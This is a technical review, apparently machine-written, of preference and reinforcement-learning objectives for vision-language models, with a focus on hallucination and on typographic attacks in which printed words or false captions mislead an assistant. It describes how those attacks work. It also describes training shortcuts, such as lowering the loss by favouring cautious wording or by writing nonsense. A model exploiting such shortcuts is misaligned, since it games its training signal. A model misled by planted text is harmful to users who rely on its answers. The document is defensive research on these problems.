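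A preference pair includes a wrong answer to avoid, which an SFT example lacks. Preference pairs therefore seem well suited to text dominance, where the likely wrong answer is the misleading word. Reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers, and it did better than SFT on false premises.

### How a model can lower the loss without looking

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two copies of the model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed while the other trains. For a picture $m$, a question $q$ and an answer $y$, let

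$$R(y \mid m) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m, q)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the training copy gives to the answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's probability. This log-ratio is positive if training has made the answer more likely. With a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_w \mid m) - R(y_l \mid m)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

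At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's log-ratio to +2 (about seven times as likely as before) and lowers the rejected one's to −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The bracket is then 2 − (−3) = 5. With β = 0.1, σ(0.1 × 5) = σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47.

The picture appears in this formula, but the model can lower the loss without using it. For example, if the preferred answers in a dataset are all cautiously worded and the rejected ones are not, the model can lower the loss by making cautious wording more likely whatever the picture shows.

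In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small assistant, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, which tests for claims that the picture doesn't support, the version trained without images did about as well as the version trained with them, or slightly better.

### Holding the answer fixed and changing the picture

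Their remedy, mDPO, adds a second comparison in which only the picture differs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y_w \mid m) - R(y_w \mid m')]\big).$$

Here $m'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of the original image. Both sides of the comparison contain the same answer, so the model can no longer use the wording to tell which side is preferred. If the log-ratio is the same for both images, this term stays at log 2, however likely the answer has become. To lower the term, the model has to raise the answer's probability more for the full image than for the crop.

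mDPO also deals with a weakness of the original loss, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same 0.47 as +2 and −3, although the preferred answer is now less likely than before training. Wang and colleagues therefore add an anchor, $-\log \sigma(\beta R(y_w \mid m))$, which rises whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely.

| | MMHalBench quality (0 to 6) | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations (%) | Real objects mentioned, AMBER (%) |
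|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, untrained | 2.11 | 58 | 75.6 |
| after DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 74.1 |
| after mDPO | 2.96 | 42 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, untrained | 2.19 | 57 | 51.8 |
| after DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 55.1 |
| after mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 52.4 |

Bunny improved considerably and LLaVA only a little. Some of Bunny's improvement may come from saying less, since its descriptions on AMBER, another hallucination test, left out more of the objects in the images. Wang and colleagues consider that loss minor.

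### An offset that does not cancel

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, object that the comparison between pictures doesn't follow from the theory behind DPO. The theory assumes that each answer has a hidden reward, which works out as

$$r(m, y) = \beta R(y \mid m) + \beta \log Z(m),$$

where $Z(m)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is impractical to compute. When two answers concern the same picture, $Z(m)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. When the pictures differ, an offset of $\beta \log [Z(m)/Z(m')]$ remains, and mDPO leaves it out.

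To illustrate the offset, suppose only two answers are possible, "monitor" and "remote", and the reference gives "monitor" a probability of 90% with the original picture and 10% with the other one. Training then multiplies the odds of "monitor" by 2.72 in both cases. Its probability rises from 90% to 96% with the original picture and from 10% to 23% with the other, so the log-ratios are 0.07 and 0.84. The image term is 0.73, worse than the 0.69 for no preference, even though training favoured "monitor" equally with both pictures. This happens because "monitor" was already so likely with the original picture that its probability had little room to rise.

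Their replacement, IC-VCO, gives the model both pictures at once and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". The loss then compares two answers to the same input:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y \mid m, m', \text{first}) - R(y' \mid m, m', \text{first})]\big),$$

where $y$ is right for the first picture and $y'$ for the second. The offset cancels because nothing differs except the answer. A mirrored term asks about the second picture. People usually give an assistant one picture at a time, so the method also trains on ordinary single-picture pairs.

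Training with IC-VCO on pictures in which an editing model had changed one detail raised LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B's average over five visual benchmarks from 59.14 to 63.35. Ordinary DPO on the same data reached 60.40, and mDPO reached 62.02. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, IC-VCO scored 0.58 points higher than mDPO. None of the five benchmarks is designed to test typographic attacks.

The offset is a flaw in the derivation, but its practical effect looks modest. In a direct test, comparing pictures did worse than comparing answers by 1.97 points on one dataset and 0.56 on the other. Even these gaps may overstate the effect, because the two versions also differ in what they train the model to do. Removing the anchor from IC-VCO lowered the score by more, 2.20 points. mDPO, which has the offset, beat ordinary DPO in all four of Deng, Zou and colleagues' comparisons.

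### Language habits and printed words

Most of this work is about invented objects, which have a different cause from typographic errors. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (Favero, Zancato and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA's predictions for each word of a caption with and without the picture. As the caption went on, the picture made less difference to the predictions and LLaVA invented more objects. It relied increasingly on what such scenes usually contain, mentioning a fridge because kitchens usually have one.

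Their preference pairs target this habit. They sampled the preferred answers while amplifying the picture's influence, and the rejected answers with no picture. Training on these pairs reduced the percentage of invented objects in LLaVA-13B's captions by 28%, compared with 25% for amplification alone.

The same approach could make a typographic attack worse, because the misleading word is part of the picture. "Fridge" is still a likely next word if the kitchen photograph is removed halfway through a caption, whereas "remote control" is likely only while the model has the photograph of the monitor with those words on it.

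Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "remote control" a probability of 60% and "computer monitor" 30% when it has the photograph, and 1% and 2% when it doesn't. Favero and colleagues' method increases the amplification as the answer gets longer. At the point where it counts the picture's effect twice, each answer's score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{with picture}}^2}{p_{\text{without picture}}},$$

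which is 36 for "remote control" and 4.5 for "computer monitor" (using percentages as fractions). The printed word's lead has grown from 2 to 1 to 8 to 1. Pairs built from such answers would prefer the wrong one.

A false caption in the prompt is more like a language habit than words printed in the image are, because it remains when the image is removed. Preference pairs that favour grounded answers might therefore help more with false captions than with printed words, although these studies test neither.

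### Pictures with an object missing

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, target language habits directly. They use a detector to find an object in a photograph and mask it out, repeating this until the detector no longer finds the object. The assistant then describes the masked picture ten times. If it mentions the missing object at least five times, they keep the picture for training. A typical picture they keep is a bathroom with the sink masked out.

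The preferred and rejected answers start with the same text and diverge at a single sentence. The preferred sentence mentions only objects that the detector can find, and the rejected one includes an invented object. Because the earlier text is shared, the training can't penalise the accurate parts of a rejected description.

The table shows TextVQA scores and results for about 800 masked pictures made from a separate set of photographs. SENTINEL is an earlier method that also compares single sentences but doesn't use masked pictures.

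| LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Said yes when asked if the missing object was there | Mentioned it in a description | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.2 | 68.6 | 58.2 |
| mDPO | 50.7 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| SENTINEL | 38.3 | 38.8 | 58.2 |
| HII-DPO | 28.1 | 18.8 | 58.2 |
| SENTINEL plus masked pictures in an image term | 13.5 | 8.6 | 57.5 |

HII-DPO also cut the share of descriptions with an invented object on a standard test, Object HalBench, from 52.7% to 4.0%. The model therefore learned more than that a masked patch means something is missing, although that alone could have been enough to do well on masked images. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B improved too, and its TextVQA score fell only slightly, from 61.2% to 60.8%.

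mDPO's drop of 10.9 points is the most important result for reading text in images. Yang and colleagues suggest that methods like mDPO penalise an answer paired with the rejected picture even when parts of the answer are still true of that picture. This is likely when the rejected picture is a random crop of the original. If the crop still contains a sign, for example, the model learns to make a correct reading of that sign less likely.

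Comparing pictures doesn't always lower scores this much, however. When Yang and colleagues added masked pictures to SENTINEL as the rejected images, the TextVQA score fell by only 0.7 points. The masked picture lacks one known object, while nobody checks what a random crop still shows. mDPO's training answers may also have changed how the model phrases its replies, which would lower its TextVQA score. The mDPO model's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, rose slightly, so it didn't get worse at everything.

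### Pairs the model makes for itself

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) start from cases where an assistant attends to the right part of a picture but still gives the wrong answer. For one kind of preference pair, they crop and enlarge the region the model attends to most. The model writes the preferred answer with the original picture and the crop, and the rejected answer with that region partly erased. For the other kind, it writes the rejected answer from a noisy copy of the picture. Neither kind uses labels from people or a stronger model.

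LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 85.10 to 87.44 on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are present, and its accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 48.2% to 55.6%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with hallucinations fell from 36.4% to 26.7%, although the final figure is 29.3% in the paper's ablation table. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also improved on POPE, from 86.90 to 88.21.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested reading only narrowly, on TextVQA questions where the model's attention inside the answer's location was more than 14 times its attention elsewhere. Accuracy on these questions rose from 66.3% to 70.1% with their method, while ordinary DPO lowered it slightly. This is encouraging, but the test leaves out questions where the model attended to the wrong place. The scores also aren't strictly comparable if each trained model had its own set of high-attention questions.

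Training on the noisy pairs could make the model worse at reading text in images. The pairs train it to answer from a noisy picture as it would from a clean one, so when noise hides a detail, it has to guess. If it guesses at a blurred sign, it will tend to produce a familiar word. The models that read "dolphiin" as "dolphin" already made this error with clear print.

### Charts with one thing changed

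*Learning More from Less* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the work closest to text-rich images. Its method, ChartCF, starts from charts whose plotting code is available. GPT-5 changes only the part of the code that determines the answer to a question, such as a bar's height, a category label or a subplot title. This produces two nearly identical charts with different right answers.

Training then makes two comparisons. The model should prefer the original answer to the altered chart's answer when given the original chart, and it should prefer the original chart to the altered one when given the original answer. The second comparison is mDPO's image term, but it uses a deliberate edit instead of a random crop.

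| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy (%) | CharXiv (scientific charts) | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4 | 83.0 |
| SFT on 4,000 original charts | 65.9 | 84.8 |
| SFT on the same charts plus their altered copies | 65.1 | 85.2 |
| Comparing answers only | 66.7 | 84.6 |
| Comparing charts only | 67.4 | 83.9 |
| Both comparisons (4,000 pairs) | 68.9 | 87.0 |

SFT on both versions of each chart did no better on CharXiv than SFT on the originals, so the extra charts alone don't explain the gain. Using both comparisons seems to help, since adding the image term raised both scores by more than two points. That increase is also some of the best evidence that the offset is tolerable in practice.

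The gain was smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which went from 73.6% to 75.4% on CharXiv and lost 0.2 points on ChartQA. Still, neither model lost much chart-reading ability, unlike Qwen2.5-VL-7B after ignore-text training.

Bao and colleagues also found that the edit has to be visible. In a separate comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 69.3% on CharXiv after training on the half of the pairs with the most obvious changes, but only 61.8%, hardly above its starting score, after training on the half with the subtlest. Unrelated changes, such as new colours, made performance worse. This is consistent with IC-VCO, which got better results from local edits than from newly generated pictures. The edit should be confined to what the answer depends on and be large enough to see, and a legible printed word meets both conditions.

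ChartCF measures how well a model reads charts, and the model is meant to accept the altered charts as shown. It doesn't show what the trained model would do with falling bars under the title "Sales rise every year".

### The nearest test on misleading words

The nearest experiment on typographic attacks used CLIP, not a chat assistant. Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, treated the true label as the preferred answer and the printed one as the rejected answer. They kept the label encoder fixed, which reduces the gap in the DPO loss to

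$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,\big(I_\theta(x) - I_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)^{\top}\big(T(y_w) - T(y_l)\big).$$

Here $I(x)$ is CLIP's embedding of the photograph, $T(y)$ is its embedding of a label, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The expression measures how far training has moved the photograph's embedding away from that of the printed label and towards that of the true one.

A second term penalises any change in CLIP's label probabilities for clean photographs. Afzali and colleagues report that the method outperformed standard training and kept CLIP's accuracy on other tasks. But if the labels name objects, as they do in most of the CLIP repairs, the second term does little to preserve CLIP's ability to read text.

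Their analysis also shows that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer faster than it raises that of the preferred one. In the example with log-ratios of +2 and −3, the loss is about 150 times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability ratio as to the same change in the preferred one's. In a typographic pair, the rejected answer is the printed word, so an assistant trained this way might mainly learn never to say what is printed, much as Lee and colleagues' pairs pushed their model away from pictured answers.

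### Building pairs that protect reading

For the photograph of a monitor with "Remote Control" printed on it, the obvious preference pair uses a question about what object the picture shows, with "computer monitor" as the preferred answer and "remote control" as the rejected one. A second pair can preserve the model's ability to read text by using the same photograph with a question about what the printed words say, and swapping the two answers. Since both pairs have the same photograph and the same two answers, the model has to use the question to tell which answer is preferred.

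Those two pairs still allow shortcuts. On object questions, the model could always reject the printed word. On text questions, it could learn to say "remote control" without reading. Adding two pairs with a photograph of an actual remote control removes both shortcuts.

| Object in the photograph | Printed words | Question | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Remote control | What object is this? | Computer monitor | Remote control |
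| Monitor | Remote control | What do the words say? | Remote control | Computer monitor |
| Remote control | Remote control | What object is this? | Remote control | Computer monitor |
| Remote control | Computer monitor | What do the words say? | Computer monitor | Remote control |

Each answer is now right once for each question, so a model that simply favours "computer monitor" lowers its loss on two rows and raises it on the other two. If that bias adds 0.5 inside σ, the loss is 0.47 on two rows and 0.97 on the others. The average is 0.72, which is worse than the 0.69 for a model with no bias. All four rows compare two answers to the same picture and question, so the offset doesn't arise either.

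The design is untested. Read-or-ignore SFT already gets a model to answer nearly all of RIO-Bench's multiple-choice object questions correctly, so any substantial gain from preference training would have to come on unfamiliar kinds of text or on reading. Preference training has one advantage there, because the rejected answer can be the exact mistake a model tends to make. For the sign edited to "MMOTEL", the pair would prefer "MMOTEL" and reject "MOTEL". The data should also include some correctly spelled signs.

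## Can a training objective make the answer depend more on the picture?

Training can make an assistant's answers depend more on the picture, and this usually improves its visual reasoning. But the assistant may still be misled by printed words in the picture, because they are part of the picture too. A training objective helps against these typographic attacks only if it treats words differently from objects, and most published objectives don't.

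### Giving the vision encoder the question

Most vision encoders never receive the question, so training can't teach them when words matter. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) removes this limitation with LIVE, an encoder that takes both the question and the picture as input.

LIVE starts from SigLIP, a CLIP-style model. SigLIP's text encoder converts the question into an embedding, or list of numbers. A linear layer turns this into extra tokens, which join the image patches at the vision encoder's input, so the question can influence the processing from the first layer on. The encoder then produces one embedding for the picture and question together, and LIVE picks the candidate answer whose embedding is most similar to this one.

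The text encoder stays frozen while the vision encoder and the linear layer train. For picture and question $i$ and answer $j$ in a batch, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i \cdot a_j + b)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of the picture with its question, $a_j$ is the embedding of the answer, and $t$ and $b$ are learned constants. The label $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer belongs to that picture and question, and −1 otherwise.

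Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers for ImageNet photographs, producing about 16.4 million examples. Each photograph has several questions. For example, one picture of mugs has a question about a mug's colour and another about the character printed on it (Donald Duck). An encoder that ignored the question would produce the same embedding for both questions and couldn't match both answers.

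For the typographic test, Mao and colleagues printed the name of a wrong ImageNet class on each picture and asked LIVE, "Ignoring text, what is the object?" In a second test, also on ImageNet pictures with a wrong class name added, the right answer was the printed word.

| Accuracy (%) | Original SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object | 48.31 | 51.48 |
| Naming the printed word | 10.48 | 38.99 |

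LIVE improved on both, but the gain in ignoring words is only 3.2 points, and LIVE still misread about three words in five.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, because the original model had neither the new training nor the instruction. Mao and colleagues don't report how LIVE did on the attacked pictures with a plain question. The wording can matter a great deal, since on ordinary ImageNet pictures a LIVE model scored 49.32% with no instruction and 68.18% with "Classify the main object." Even the higher score may reflect some loss, because the researchers say training on more elaborate questions lowered LIVE's accuracy at plain classification.

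The phrase "ignoring text" may also be a poor choice. According to the paper, the frozen text encoder may not represent negation reliably, so an instruction that mentions text could shift the encoder's output towards text.

It is also unclear how often LIVE can do both tasks on the same picture. If both tests use the same pictures, an encoder that gives one fixed answer per picture can't have two scores that add up to more than 100%. LIVE's add up to 90.5%, so they don't rule out that it only reads the text in some pictures and only recognises the objects in others. An attention map of an apple labelled "iPod" is more encouraging, because LIVE attended to the label when asked for the text and to the apple when asked for the fruit, but this is a single chosen example.

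The paper's main result, a 34-point lead on the MMVP benchmark, is probably inflated. MMVP consists of pairs of similar pictures. The earlier systems' scores are consistent with giving credit only when both pictures in a pair are right, while LIVE's 76.3% appears to count each picture separately. Under the stricter rule, LIVE would score at least 52.6% (2 × 76.3 − 100), still more than 10 points ahead of the earlier systems.

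Mao and colleagues tested LIVE on its own, not inside a chat assistant. An assistant that used it would have to process the picture again for every new question. *Steerable Visual Representations* (2026) describes a way to add the question that might limit the damage to ordinary recognition. The method inserts small layers into an existing encoder, with gates that start closed, so the encoder initially behaves as before. The training task is to mark the image patches that match a prompt, which could teach the encoder to locate a word without teaching it to read the word.

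### Rewarding answers that change when the picture is masked

A more common approach keeps the architecture unchanged and rewards the model for relying on the image. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 errors by a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and attributed 67% of them to misperceiving the picture. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average.

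PAPO also computes how likely the same answers would be if a random 60% of the image patches were blacked out. Training maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m, q)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid m_{\text{mask}}, q)\big],$$

where $m$ is the picture, $m_{\text{mask}}$ the masked copy and $q$ the question. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when masking makes no difference to the model's answer probabilities, and grows as they move apart. The weight $\gamma$ is 0.01 or 0.02.

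The weight has to be small because a model can also increase the divergence by writing nonsense. At $\gamma = 0.04$, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 34.4% on average, compared with 47.9% for GRPO alone. For larger models and some other settings, Wang, Guo and colleagues add a penalty on erratic output.

With these precautions, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on tests of mathematics, logic and counting from 58.8% to 61.7%. Most of the gain came from counting, which rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper also reports a 17.5% relative improvement over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but DAPO's training had collapsed in that comparison. Adding a penalty to stabilise DAPO cut PAPO's lead from 8.2 points to 0.9.

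Reading text in pictures also improved slightly. On OCRBench v2, the 7B model scored 32.1% with PAPO and 31.2% with GRPO, and the gap was similar for the 3B model. So making answers depend more on the picture doesn't seem to damage reading, at least on this test, probably because reading the text is itself a way of using the picture. For the same reason, the method offers no obvious protection from misleading words in a picture, and Wang, Guo and colleagues didn't test it on any.

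### When the misleading word makes the answer change

Suppose the mask hides the words in the photograph of a monitor with "Remote Control" printed on it, but leaves the monitor recognisable. These invented probabilities are for two models that respond identically to the masked picture.

| Probability of each answer (%) | Remote control | Computer monitor | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture, model that follows the words | 60 | 30 | 10 |
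| Full picture, model that disregards the words | 2 | 88 | 10 |
| Masked picture, either model | 2 | 50 | 48 |

The divergence is 1.73 for the model that follows the words and 0.34 for the model that ignores them. The misled model therefore gets about five times the bonus, because the words change its answer.

A different mask could hide the monitor and leave the words, which would favour the right answer, but random masks will usually hide the words and leave part of the monitor visible. PAPO masks each patch of 14 by 14 pixels with a probability of 60%. A word that covers eight patches stays fully visible in only about one in 1,500 masks (0.4⁸), while a monitor that covers hundreds of patches nearly always keeps around 40% of its area. A word can stay legible with a patch or two missing, but it is still much easier to obscure than a large object.

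GRPO's reward for correct answers would discourage the model from trusting print if the training data included misleading words, since the answer "remote control" would get no reward. But PAPO's training set consists of problems about mathematics, science, charts and social topics, where the printed words and numbers are presumably nearly always true, so nothing in the data discourages that trust.

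Measuring dependence for each token doesn't solve the problem. *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measure how much the picture affects each token of the answer, so that training can concentrate on the tokens that depend on it. In the first study, these were mostly numbers, geometric concepts and logical operators. Numbers in a diagram are often printed there, so the measure counts reading them as visual dependence.

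*PRPO* (2026) adds a check for "brittle anchors", tokens that depend strongly on the picture but also on unstable pixel-level details. A clear printed word would probably pass this check, because Lu and colleagues found that its influence largely persisted when they changed the font, tilt and contrast.

Deliberate edits, unlike random masks, can separate a model's use of objects from its use of the words in a picture. If an edit replaces the monitor with a keyboard but keeps the words "Remote Control", only a model that uses the object is likely to change its answer. If an edit changes the words but keeps the monitor, the answer to a question about the object should stay the same and the answer to a question about the text should change. *CF-VLM* (2025) makes single, targeted edits of this general kind and trains a model to reject the edited picture as a match for the original caption. Like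 mDPO's comparison between pictures, this method separates the two only if the edits are chosen for that purpose.

### Does sensitivity to the picture help in a conflict?

The closest direct test puts false text beside the picture. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARGO-VL*, prepared each question in four versions, in which the picture and a retrieved passage were both right, only the picture was right, only the passage was right, or neither was. They trained Qwen3.5-9B in several ways, including GRPO with a bonus for sensitivity to changes in the picture. Their own method scores all four versions together, rewarding the model for following whichever source is right and for declining to answer when neither is.

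| Accuracy (%) | Only the picture is right | Only the text is right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.8 | 89.5 |
| SFT | 43.8 | 99.6 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 99.6 |
| GRPO with visual-sensitivity bonus | 43.5 | 99.3 |
| CARGO-VL | 48.1 | 100.0 |

The sensitivity bonus added 0.4 points on questions where only the picture was right. The test has 283 questions of each kind, so that is about one question. CARGO-VL scored 4.6 points higher than the bonus, a difference of about 13 questions. Without the reward for switching sources correctly, its score fell to 44.9%. These results are averages over three training runs, but the test is small, and even the best model failed on more than half of the questions where it should have followed the picture.

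The result supports rewarding a model for choosing the right source over rewarding it for visual sensitivity in general. It is weaker evidence about separating words from objects, because following the picture can itself require reading text in it. Some of the training questions come from TextVQA, and in one test example the picture supports the year 2019 while the passage claims 2020.

### Making the model point to its evidence

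Other objectives require the model to show which part of the picture supports its answer. ViGoRL, the method in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), attaches a pair of coordinates to each reasoning step. In *Ground-R1* (2025), the model draws a box around a region, software enlarges that region, and the model uses the enlarged image to answer.

Neither requirement rules out a typographic error. If "Remote Control" is written across a monitor's screen, a model that points to the words is also pointing to the monitor. Cropping the image to the monitor leaves the words in view, and a tighter crop around the words makes them larger.

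Boxes drawn by people offer a better signal. *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning* (2025) rewards both correct answers and overlap with such boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by the two boxes. If the annotated box surrounds a monitor measuring 400 by 300 pixels, a model that boxes only the words inside it, measuring 200 by 30, gets an overlap of 5%. For a question about the text, the annotated box would surround the words instead, so the reward could teach the model to look in different places for different questions. But a model could still box the monitor and answer "remote control", losing the reward for correctness and keeping the one for overlap. *PointRL* (2026) already penalises one shortcut in its own training, copying a reference cue from the instruction.

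None of these four papers appears to test misleading printed words, but one of the methods has been tested with false captions. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ViGoRL and four other models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. False captions substantially reduced accuracy across these models. ViGoRL and SpaceR, which were both trained with spatially guided rewards, tended to keep more probability on the right answer, although the five models also differed in their training data.

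Zhao and colleagues got a clearer improvement without any pointing. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, rewarding correct answers in the required format. They gave 10% of the examples a false caption and 10% a true one, so that the model wouldn't learn to distrust every caption. Another 20% began with a true or false piece of reasoning. After training, the model's accuracy with false captions came close to its normal accuracy.

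### Which objectives separate reading from recognising?

To separate the two, an objective has to reward different uses of the same picture depending on the question. LIVE's training does this, and it is the only method here with published scores for both ignoring and reading a misleading printed word. Those scores come from one encoder tested outside an assistant, and they show a large gain in reading and a small one in ignoring. Human-drawn boxes could do the same if annotators marked objects for object questions and words for text questions, but nobody appears to have tried this against typographic attacks.

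Rewarding a model for changing its answer when random image patches are removed doesn't distinguish text it should read from text it should ignore. Adding this reward to read-or-ignore training might still improve perception in general, but the model would have to learn when to read from the correct answers in the training data. Waseda and colleagues' models largely learned when to read from correct answers alone.
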